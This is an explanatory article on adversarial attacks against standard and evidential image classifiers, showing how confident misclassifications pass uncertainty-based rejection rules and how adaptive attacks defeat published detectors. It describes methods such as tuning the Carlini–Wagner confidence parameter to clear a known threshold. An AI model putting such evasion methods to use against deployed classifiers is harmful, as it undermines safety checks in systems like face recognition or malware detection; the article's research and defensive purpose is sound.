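# Overconfident errors of standard and evidential classifiers under adversarial attack

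## Confidence, evidence and the option to reject

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and the good ones are usually right on ordinary photographs. But someone who knows the network can often make it misclassify a photograph by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example and the method that produces it an adversarial attack. This weakness matters most where someone stands to gain from a wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed to driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection.

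A classifier can output an uncertainty score with each answer, which lets a system reject uncertain answers and pass those cases to a person or a slower backup. This precaution fails when an attack causes a wrong answer but leaves the uncertainty score low, as some attacks do. An overconfident adversarial error is a wrong answer of this kind, with a score low enough that the system accepts it and acts on it as it would on a correct one.

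How often a classifier makes overconfident errors might depend on how it measures uncertainty. The standard classifier outputs a single set of class probabilities. The evidential classifier, introduced in 2018, outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Its inventors reported that this made it more robust to attack.

### Probabilities from softmax

A neural network for K classes ends in K numbers, one per class, called logits. They may be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. A standard classifier converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit z and divides by the total:

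p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and sum to one. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and people commonly read that probability as the network's confidence. With three classes, logits of 3.33, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so small differences between them can produce high confidence. A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 5 higher is 148 times as probable. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The output therefore shows how the classes compare with one another, but not whether the input resembles the training data.

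Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) illustrated the problem in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* by rotating a handwritten digit 1 step by step. LeNet, a small, widely used network with a softmax output, classified the digit correctly at small angles. It classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high probability for these wrong classes. These errors occurred without an adversarial attack, because the rotated images were outside the training data and softmax still divided the whole probability among the ten digits.

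### Evidence and the Dirichlet distribution

Sensoy and colleagues kept the network and replaced its last step. In place of softmax they put a function that allows no negative outputs, and they treated the K resulting numbers as evidence, e_1 to e_K, for the K classes. Adding one to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

α_k = e_k + 1

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. With three classes, each set is a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty in one class and the centre represents equal probabilities. The density at each point is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(α_k − 1). When the evidence is zero, every α_k is 1 and every exponent is 0, so the density is flat and no set of probabilities is more plausible than another. Sensoy and colleagues identify this state with the answer "I do not know", which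 softmax cannot express. Evidence for one class shifts the density towards that class's corner, and more total evidence concentrates it more tightly.

The sum of the parameters, S = α_1 + … + α_K, is the Dirichlet strength. The classifier uses the mean of the distribution as its prediction, so the predicted probability of class k is α_k / S. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, the network finds 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others. The parameters are then 41 for the first class and 1 for each of the other nine, so S is 50 and the first class has a probability of 41/50, or 0.82.

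The network learns to output evidence through a training loss that rewards evidence for the right class and penalises misleading evidence. It does not look up training images at prediction time, so 40 units of evidence does not mean 40 remembered images, although *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) describes the parameters as pseudo-counts of observed samples. An attacker can manipulate the amount of evidence just as they can any other output of the network.

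Kopetzki and colleagues group evidential classifiers with several other Dirichlet-based classifiers, which also output Dirichlet parameters. Prior networks learn from an extra set of unfamiliar inputs, on which they are trained to output a flat distribution. Posterior networks estimate how dense the training data are around an input. The same uncertainty scores apply to all of these classifiers.

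### Scores for uncertainty

The simplest score is vacuity, K / S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues derive it from a theory of belief in which each class receives a belief of e_k / S and the remainder is uncertainty. In the ten-class example, the first class receives 40/50, or 0.8, and vacuity is the remaining 10/50, or 0.2.

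Predictive entropy looks at the class probabilities instead:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for three classes is about 1.10 nats. A standard classifier also has a predictive entropy, since the formula needs only probabilities, but it has no vacuity, because vacuity requires S and softmax does not supply it.

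These scores can disagree. If a three-class network outputs α = (10, 10, 10), S is 30 and vacuity is only 0.10, but predictive entropy is at its maximum of 1.10 nats because the evidence is split equally among the classes. With α = (1, 1, 1), entropy is the same, but vacuity is 1 because there is no evidence. The literature calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the data. Kopetzki and colleagues give the example of a fair coin toss, where knowing more about the coin would not help predict the result. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is epistemic.

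Another score, differential entropy, measures how widely the Dirichlet density spreads over the triangle. It is highest for the flat distribution and falls as the density concentrates around a point. Because it describes a density, it can be negative, and its values are mainly useful for comparison with each other. Kopetzki and colleagues used it in most of their tests. They also used S, which they called precision, and mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the sets of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution.

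### Accepting and rejecting

Once a score u(x) exists for each input x, a system can set a threshold τ, accept the prediction if u(x) ≤ τ, and reject it otherwise. This is now usually called selective classification. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957.

Two numbers describe the performance of a classifier that can reject inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. If it sees 1,000 photographs, accepts 800 and gets 40 of the 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Neither number is very informative alone, because a classifier can lower its selective risk by rejecting nearly everything or reach full coverage by rejecting nothing. A risk–coverage curve shows the trade-off at every threshold, and some benchmarks summarize the curve as a single number, such as the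 AUGRC.

In practice a designer fixes one quantity and optimises the other. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both versions: choose a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or choose a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took the former route with networks that were already trained. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they guaranteed an error of 2% with probability 99.9% while accepting almost 60% of the test images. (An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses.)

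That figure is impressive, but it applies to ordinary photographs. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same source as those used to set the threshold, so it fails when an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that the classifier handles badly. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, therefore recompute coverage and selective risk on attacked inputs. Their stated aim is the lowest possible risk on those inputs at a required level of coverage. The coverage requirement keeps a classifier from scoring well merely by refusing to answer whenever someone tampers with the input. This matters because a slightly altered photograph of a frog still has a correct answer.

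### How large an attack may be

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with one of a horse, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore bound the perturbation, the difference between the attacked input and the original. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is any valid input within distance ε of a correctly classified original that the classifier assigns to a different class.

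Distance has two common meanings here. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Sournac and colleagues use an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 128/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An 8-bit image has 256 levels of brightness, so the L-infinity limit allows every value in the image to change by up to 8 levels.

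The L2 limit applies to the combined change across all of an image's values. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Within the L2 limit, an attacker can shift a single value by 128 levels or every value by about 2.3 levels. An attack that shifts every value by the full L-infinity limit has an L2 size of about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the L2 limit. Results under the two limits are therefore not interchangeable, and an attack size is hard to interpret without its distance measure.

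### How attackers find the change

The standard attacks use the gradient of a loss function, as training does. The loss measures how badly the network does on an example, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient with respect to the image shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss.

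Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full allowance ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

They explain why this works with arithmetic. Consider a unit that multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the products. If each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε, and an image has thousands of inputs.

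FGSM takes a single step using a gradient that is exact only at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the allowed region. An attacker can also run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 random starts for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close to one another. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would do little better, but they called it a conjecture.

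PGD can still fail, which makes a weak classifier look strong. Croce and Hein blamed its fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. They found a CIFAR-10 classifier on which nearly all the gradient entries were zero and PGD had almost no effect. The attack worked much better after they divided the logits by a constant, which leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the classifier's high confidence had been hiding its weakness.

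Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The other two are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients and only queries the classifier. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the gap was more than 10%.

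AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It counts a success when the predicted class changes, and none of its objectives refers to an uncertainty score. This limits its use for testing systems that reject inputs, because an attacker must then avoid rejection as well as change the label.

### Three classes and a threshold

In an invented example, an evidential classifier has three classes, and the system accepts a prediction if its predictive entropy is at most 0.5 nats. A weak attack and a strong attack each alter an image from class 1 within the permitted limit.

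| Input | α | S | Vacuity | Class probabilities | Predictive entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (28, 1, 1) | 30 | 0.10 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.29 | correct, accepted |
| Weak attack | (5, 6, 1) | 12 | 0.25 | 0.42, 0.50, 0.08 | 0.92 | wrong, rejected |
| Strong attack | (1, 28, 1) | 30 | 0.10 | 0.03, 0.93, 0.03 | 0.29 | wrong, accepted |

The weak attack changes the label, but the rule rejects the altered input. The attack removes most of the evidence for class 1 and adds only a little for class 2, so both scores rise. At the boundary between two classes, where the two leading classes tie, neither can have a probability above one half, so the entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A threshold of 0.5 therefore rejects an attack that only just crosses the boundary.

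The strong attack pushes the image across the decision boundary. All 27 units of evidence now support class 2, and both scores return exactly to their values for the clean image. Differential entropy does the same, going from about −4.80 for the clean image to −2.11 after the weak attack and back to −4.80 after the strong one. If these three inputs were the entire test set, coverage would be two thirds and selective risk one half.

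The attacker does not need to move all the evidence. Parameters of (1, 13, 1) have only 12 units of evidence, compared with 27 for the clean image, but their entropy of 0.49 is low enough for the system to accept the input. A threshold on vacuity might catch that case, since vacuity has doubled to 0.20. Removing the evidence for the right class does not guarantee acceptance, however. Parameters of (1, 14, 15) give class 1 the same probability as the strong attack does, and therefore the same cross-entropy loss, but the entropy is 0.82 and the system rejects the input. The ordinary PGD objective does not explicitly favor either outcome. Nevertheless, Kopetzki and colleagues found that PGD label attacks seemed to produce examples about as certain as the originals, while the weaker FGSM attacks were easier to detect.

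The strong attack avoids rejection because vacuity, predictive entropy, differential entropy and mutual information all treat the classes alike. Swapping the parameters of class 1 and class 2 leaves each score unchanged. In the triangle picture, a limit on entropy therefore creates an accepted region of the same size around every corner, including the wrong ones. Sournac and colleagues illustrate this for three classes, with an attack that moves the mean of the distribution to a wrong corner while the prediction stays accepted.

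A less symmetrical score would not help much, because the classifier should also output (1, 28, 1) for a clean image of class 2. No rule based only on the parameters can therefore reject the attacked image without also rejecting the clean one.

### The same blind spot in both classifiers

Nothing in the example depends on the classifier being evidential. Take the logarithm of each Dirichlet parameter and feed the results to softmax as if they were logits. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and what remains is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, an identity that Sournac and colleagues use in their own method:

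exp(ln α_k) / (exp(ln α_1) + … + exp(ln α_K)) = α_k / S

A standard classifier with logits (ln 28, 0, 0), or about (3.33, 0, 0), therefore gives the same probabilities as the evidential classifier does for the clean image, and the same entropy of 0.29 nats. If an attack changes those logits to (0, 3.33, 0), the standard classifier makes the same error at the same entropy, and the rule accepts it. Any system that rejects on predictive entropy can miss such low-entropy errors from either kind of classifier.

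The evidential classifier also provides the strength S, the sum of the α values. Multiplying every α by the same factor changes S but not the probabilities or their entropy, and softmax has no counterpart to this change. S could therefore reveal an attack that weakens the evidence without spreading it among the classes. It cannot reveal an attack that only moves the same α values to different classes, because their sum stays the same.

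The arithmetic shows that the scores would not reveal a strong attack, but it doesn't prove that such an attack exists for a given network. Any protection has to come from the earlier step, in which the network turns pixels into logits or evidence. An evidential classifier would expose attacks only if small harmful changes yielded less evidence, or evidence divided among the classes, rather than plenty of evidence for the wrong class. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks behave this way.

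## 2013 to 2018: standard classifiers make confident errors under attack

The first work on adversarial examples was about wrong labels, and confidence came into it a year later. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network output that class. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised a sum instead:

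c · |r| + loss(x + r, wrong class)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network's output moves towards the chosen class. They adjusted the constant c to find a small change that still altered the label.

The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied, including AlexNet, a well-known network for ImageNet. In their illustration, AlexNet classifies a whole column of slightly altered photographs as ostriches. The average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

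Random noise did far less damage than the attacks. On MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, attacks with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise more than fifteen times as large left about half the digits correctly classified. The attacks also worked to some extent on other networks. Images altered to fool one network caused a 5.9% error rate in a second network trained on entirely different images. Enlarging the same changes to a typical size of 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

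Szegedy and colleagues did not report how confident the networks were in these wrong answers. Their method looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and that change ends just past the decision boundary, so there is little reason to expect high confidence. The weak attack in the three-class example also ended just past the boundary, and the threshold rejected it.

### How confident the wrong answers were

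In their best-known example, published in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda with one step of FGSM at ε = 0.007. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the picture, gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the attack and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. Accepting only answers above 90% confidence would not have caught this error, and would have rejected the original correct answer.

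According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, saving the altered panda picture as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the attack, because the change is made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by rounding every altered pixel to a valid 8-bit value before counting a success. On ImageNet, they could still obtain any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

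One photograph is weak evidence about networks in general, so Goodfellow and colleagues attacked whole test sets with FGSM and reported the error rate and the average confidence in the wrong answers. Most of their networks were maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Network | Test set | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
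|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random changes of ±ε | MNIST | 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise up to ε | MNIST | 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Larger maxout, adversarially trained | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
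| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These are large attacks by today's standards. On MNIST, ε = 0.25 allows each pixel to change by about 64 brightness levels, eight times the L-infinity limit now usual for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that people can still read the digits, since nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. Their ε for CIFAR-10 applies to rescaled pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be read directly as a number of brightness levels.

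The maxout network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%, so at least 76% of them must have had a confidence above 90%. If more than 24% had been at 90% or less, the average would have been below 97.6% even with all the others at 100%. A system that accepted only answers with confidence above 90% would therefore have accepted a wrong answer for at least 68% of the attacked digits. The same calculation gives at least 57% for the CIFAR-10 network.

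Adversarial training cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining errors was 81.4%. Training with random noise barely changed either number.

In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each output is high only near a particular point in the space of images and fades with distance from it. The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Its confidence can fall this low because it scores each class separately, whereas ten softmax probabilities must sum to 1. It is therefore possible for a classifier to lower its confidence when it is fooled. However, Goodfellow and colleagues could not get deeper RBF networks to fit even their training data well, and they tested the RBF network only with FGSM, which does not try to produce a confident answer.

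### Why the errors are confident

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the linearity of neural networks. The argument is easiest to follow with two classes, where the softmax probability depends only on the margin m, the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one:

probability of the right class = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Suppose that near a given image both logits are linear functions of the inputs. The margin is then linear too, and its weight on each input is the difference between the two classes' weights, d_i. As with the single unit described earlier, an attacker does best to move every input by ε against the sign of its weight, and the total shift is

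shift = ε · (|d_1| + … + |d_n|)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If the average |d_i| is 0.05, the sum is 153.6, and an attack of 8/255 shifts the margin by about 4.8. An image with a margin of +2, which gives the right class a probability of 88%, ends at −2.8, which gives the wrong class 94%. (This ignores pixels that are already black or white and can move only one way.)

The margin reaches zero at about 3.3 brightness levels, and the attack then uses its remaining budget of almost five levels to raise confidence in the wrong class. At 6.6 levels, twice the distance to the boundary, the classifier is exactly as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. To produce a confident error in this picture, an attack therefore needs only a budget well above what it takes to change the label.

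Random noise does little harm because the signs of its changes are random, so most of their contributions to the margin cancel. With every |d_i| equal to 0.05, a random change of 8/255 per input typically shifts the margin by only 0.09, about 1/55 of the attack's effect.

A margin of 2 is small for a modern network. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network that typically leaves the other nine classes a combined probability of only 0.0000008, which implies a margin of about 14 or more. A margin this large gives no extra protection if it comes from scaling up the logits. Multiplying all the logits by seven raises the margin from 2 to 14, but it also multiplies the weights by seven, so the attack shifts the margin by about 34 instead of 4.8. The boundary is still 3.3 levels away, and the error is more confident because the wrong class now ends with a probability within a few billionths of 1.

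Carlini and Wagner's results on a defence called defensive distillation fit this account. The defence divides a network's logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not in use. Training at a temperature of 100 raised the typical size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, but earlier attacks failed because their gradients rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner used a loss that avoids this rounding problem, and their attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average change to an image that the attack needed was essentially uncorrelated with the temperature.

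### Where the linear picture stops holding

FGSM finds the worst possible change for a linear model, such as logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Most deep networks are only piecewise linear. Their usual hidden unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. This divides the input space into regions, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) describe in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The logits are a linear function of the input inside each region, but the weights of that function change at every border, so the formula for the shift is exact only while the attack stays within the starting region.

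Whether a single gradient step is enough can depend on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. However, the gradient at the original image was often a poor estimate of that line's direction. FGSM, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, reached a randomly chosen wrong class on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, at any step size. Repeating small steps raised these figures to 100%, 100% and 99%. On ImageNet, one step was enough when the attacker would accept any wrong class.

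The linear picture also predicts that confidence in the wrong class keeps rising with ε. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits for one MNIST digit and saw roughly this pattern, with straight segments and wrong answers that stayed the same over a wide range of ε. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports a different pattern for a much larger collection of CIFAR-10 networks. Under FGSM, their average confidence in the predicted class drops again once ε is large enough.

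Researchers also disagreed about where adversarial examples lie. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they occupy rare "pockets", scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. On the linear account, they fill broad regions, and an attack needs only roughly the right direction. The linear account better explains why different networks make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and the RBF network, however, the figure was 54.3%, so linearity probably does not explain everything.

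PGD handles the bends by recomputing the gradient after each small step, and Hein and colleagues measured how this attack affects confidence. They ran 80 steps against ordinarily trained networks, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on three sets of colour images. On CIFAR-10, the average top probability was 0.949 for clean images and 1.000, to three decimals, for attacked ones. They also set a confidence threshold that 95% of the clean images passed. On MNIST, 99.2% of the attacked images passed it, and on each of the other three sets 100% did, after rounding. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 97% of the time, so rejecting the less confident inputs would mostly have removed clean images. The ε used for the colour images was more than three times the usual 8/255. The published results don't include error rates under attack,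 so they don't show how many of the attacked images that passed the threshold were misclassified.

### Confidence as a setting of the attack

So far high confidence has been a side effect of trying to raise the loss. Carlini and Wagner made it something the attacker can choose. Their attack looks for an image x′ close to the original x that the network assigns to a target class t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

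Here Z_t is the logit of the target class and Z_other is the largest logit among the remaining classes. The function f is positive when Z_other is larger than Z_t, and it falls as Z_t increases relative to Z_other. Once Z_t exceeds Z_other by κ, f stays at −κ even if the gap grows, so the search then only tries to make the change to the input smaller.

With κ = 0 the attack stops as soon as the target draws level. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that such an example is fragile, because a further slight change may restore the original label. With a larger κ the attacker can work out the confidence in advance. If the target's logit leads every other by κ in a ten-class problem, its probability is at least

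1 / (1 + 9 · exp(−κ))

With ten classes, if the wrong class's logit leads every other logit by at least κ, its softmax probability is at least 94% for κ = 5 and 99.96% for κ = 10. An attacker who knows that a system rejects predictions with less than 99% confidence can set κ to 6.8, and any example that reaches the full lead will pass.

Making an error confident requires a larger change to the image than just changing the label. In the worked case above, a lead of 6.8 for the wrong class requires a total shift of 8.8 and therefore a change of almost 15 brightness levels, nearly twice the allowance. If the logits are seven times as large, the same lead requires only a slightly larger change than the one that changes the label. Confident errors may therefore require the smallest changes in the networks that are most confident on clean images.

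Carlini and Wagner kept κ at 0 in their main experiments and raised it to make examples that also fool a second network. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and varied κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples made for one network that also fooled the other rose steadily, approaching 100% at a κ of about 20. Reaching that level against a network protected by defensive distillation took a κ of 40. An attacker without access to the real classifier can therefore make examples that a substitute misclassifies with high confidence and expect many of them to fool the real one. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner went on to bypass ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Other attacks, such as those in *Calibration Attacks* (2024), change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label.

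### Confident answers to meaningless images

Two findings from the same years are easy to confuse with these errors, but they concern inputs that have no correct class and should be rejected. An attacked photograph still has a correct class and lies very close to images that the network classifies correctly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from scratch to maximise a network's confidence, and obtained patterns that no person would recognise. An MNIST network classified such patterns as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%. For ImageNet, the median was 88.11% with regular patterns but only 21.59% with images that resembled static. Hein and colleagues studied inputs far from the training data. They proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number pushes the confidence in some class arbitrarily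 close to 100%. Real images have a limited range of brightness, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

Training a network to be uncertain on noise does not necessarily make it uncertain on attacked photographs. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images. Its average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, but its confidence on attacked photographs stayed at 1.000. A stronger version of the training also searched near each noise image for the image the network classified most confidently, and trained on that. This lowered average confidence on attacked photographs to 0.633, but 59% of them still passed the confidence threshold that 95% of clean images passed.

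### What current benchmarks measure

The networks and most of the attacks in these experiments are now outdated. The standard comparison today is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on each entry. It concentrates on defended networks, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255. Ten models that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from this ranking had accuracies under attack between 43.21% and 70.69%, so even the best misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images.

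These scores don't directly measure undefended standard classifiers, but older results suggest that such classifiers would do badly. Carlini and Wagner's attack made the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.013, or just over three brightness levels. That is less than half of what RobustBench allows, and RobustBench does not require the attacker to produce a particular class.

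According to *VanillaBench*, the RobustBench leaderboard records each model's accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, its architecture, its publication details and any extra training data. That list does not include the confidence of wrong answers, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how many of their errors a rejection rule would catch.

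## 2017 to 2023: rejecting uncertain inputs, and attackers who know the rule

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers turned to detecting these inputs and rejecting them, which seemed easier. The system would compare a score with a threshold, as before, but the score could be something other than the classifier's own confidence. Many researchers proposed looking for signs of an attack inside the network.

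### Rejecting attacks or rejecting errors

Papers on this subject often mix the aim of rejecting inputs that someone has altered with the aim of rejecting inputs that the classifier would get wrong. For an ordinary network under attack, these are almost the same inputs. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD, and its accuracy fell from 95.36% to 0.22%. The two groups overlapped less for an adversarially trained network, which classified 82.67% of clean images and 53.58% of attacked ones correctly.

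Suppose this second network sees 100 clean images and 100 attacked ones, and correctly labels about 83 of the clean images and 54 of the attacked ones. A perfect detector of attacks would accept all the clean images, including 17 errors, and reject 54 correct answers. A perfect detector of errors would accept exactly the 137 correctly labeled images. Pang and colleagues therefore argue for rejecting errors. Several other papers count every rejection of an attacked image as a success, even when the classifier would have been right, which makes their results look better than an error-based count would.

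### Looking for attacks inside the network

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, suspected that an attack reaches the wrong class by producing patterns in the network's late layers that natural images do not. SafetyNet reduces each ReLU output in a late layer to one of two or four levels, which turns the layer's state into a discrete code. A second classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), compares this code with stored codes from natural and attacked images. The system rejects the input if its code looks like the product of an attack.

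High-confidence adversarial examples were easier to detect. An attack that stopped just past the decision boundary left a fairly normal code but low confidence in the wrong class. Raising that confidence made the code more abnormal. Lu and colleagues therefore added a rule to catch the low-confidence errors. On CIFAR-10, it rejected any image whose second-highest class probability was more than a quarter of the highest, including 7.22% of the clean images.

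They then attacked the classifier and the detector together, using four attack methods. On CIFAR-10, between 6.9% and 22.0% of the attacked images were both misclassified and undetected. Adding the confidence rule lowered this range to between 3.4% and 9.9%. ImageNet was harder to protect. With both the detector and the confidence rule in place, the range across five attacks was 2.3% to 23.2%.

If confident errors always left abnormal codes, a system could catch the errors that a confidence threshold misses. The experiments are weak evidence that they do. The attacks had to produce a wrong label and pass the detector, but they did not have to produce high confidence. The detector was also hard to attack by following gradients, because its score hardly changes unless the code is already close to a stored example. Lu and colleagues called this gradient obfuscation and regarded it as a strength.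 To attack the detector, they had to replace it with a smoother approximation, which they admitted could be quite inaccurate. An attack that fails under those conditions may have missed errors that the system would accept.

The comparison detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier, had better-behaved gradients. Two of the four attacks on it produced images with an average confidence of about 96%, slightly above the 95.45% for clean images. An attacker could therefore achieve both high confidence and a normal appearance, at least against this detector.

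### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They did not test SafetyNet, but they did test the detector that SafetyNet had been compared with. They considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows the detector completely, and one who knows its type and training method but not its parameters.

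An attacker who knows the detection rule can run an adaptive attack. This generally replaces the usual loss, which depends only on the label, with one that is low only when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image as natural. The attacker then minimises this loss with a strong iterative search, keeping the change to the image small.

None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. One of the ten was a network with an additional class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the attacks by someone unaware of it. An informed attacker succeeded every time, and the average change needed to fool the network was only 10% larger than without the detector.

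The most resistant detector measured uncertainty by running the network many times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and rejected the input if the outputs varied too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. It still caught 60% against Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They concluded that their loss function was badly suited to the search, and with a better one, 98% of the attacks succeeded. The changes needed on CIFAR-10 were about five times as large as before but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner described this detector as the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

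A high detection rate against existing attacks is weak evidence of security, and an adaptive attack may fail only because its loss was poorly chosen. Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to show that an attacker who knows the defence cannot evade it, and to report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of natural images. They also warned against relying on MNIST, because the detector that did best there was useless on CIFAR-10.

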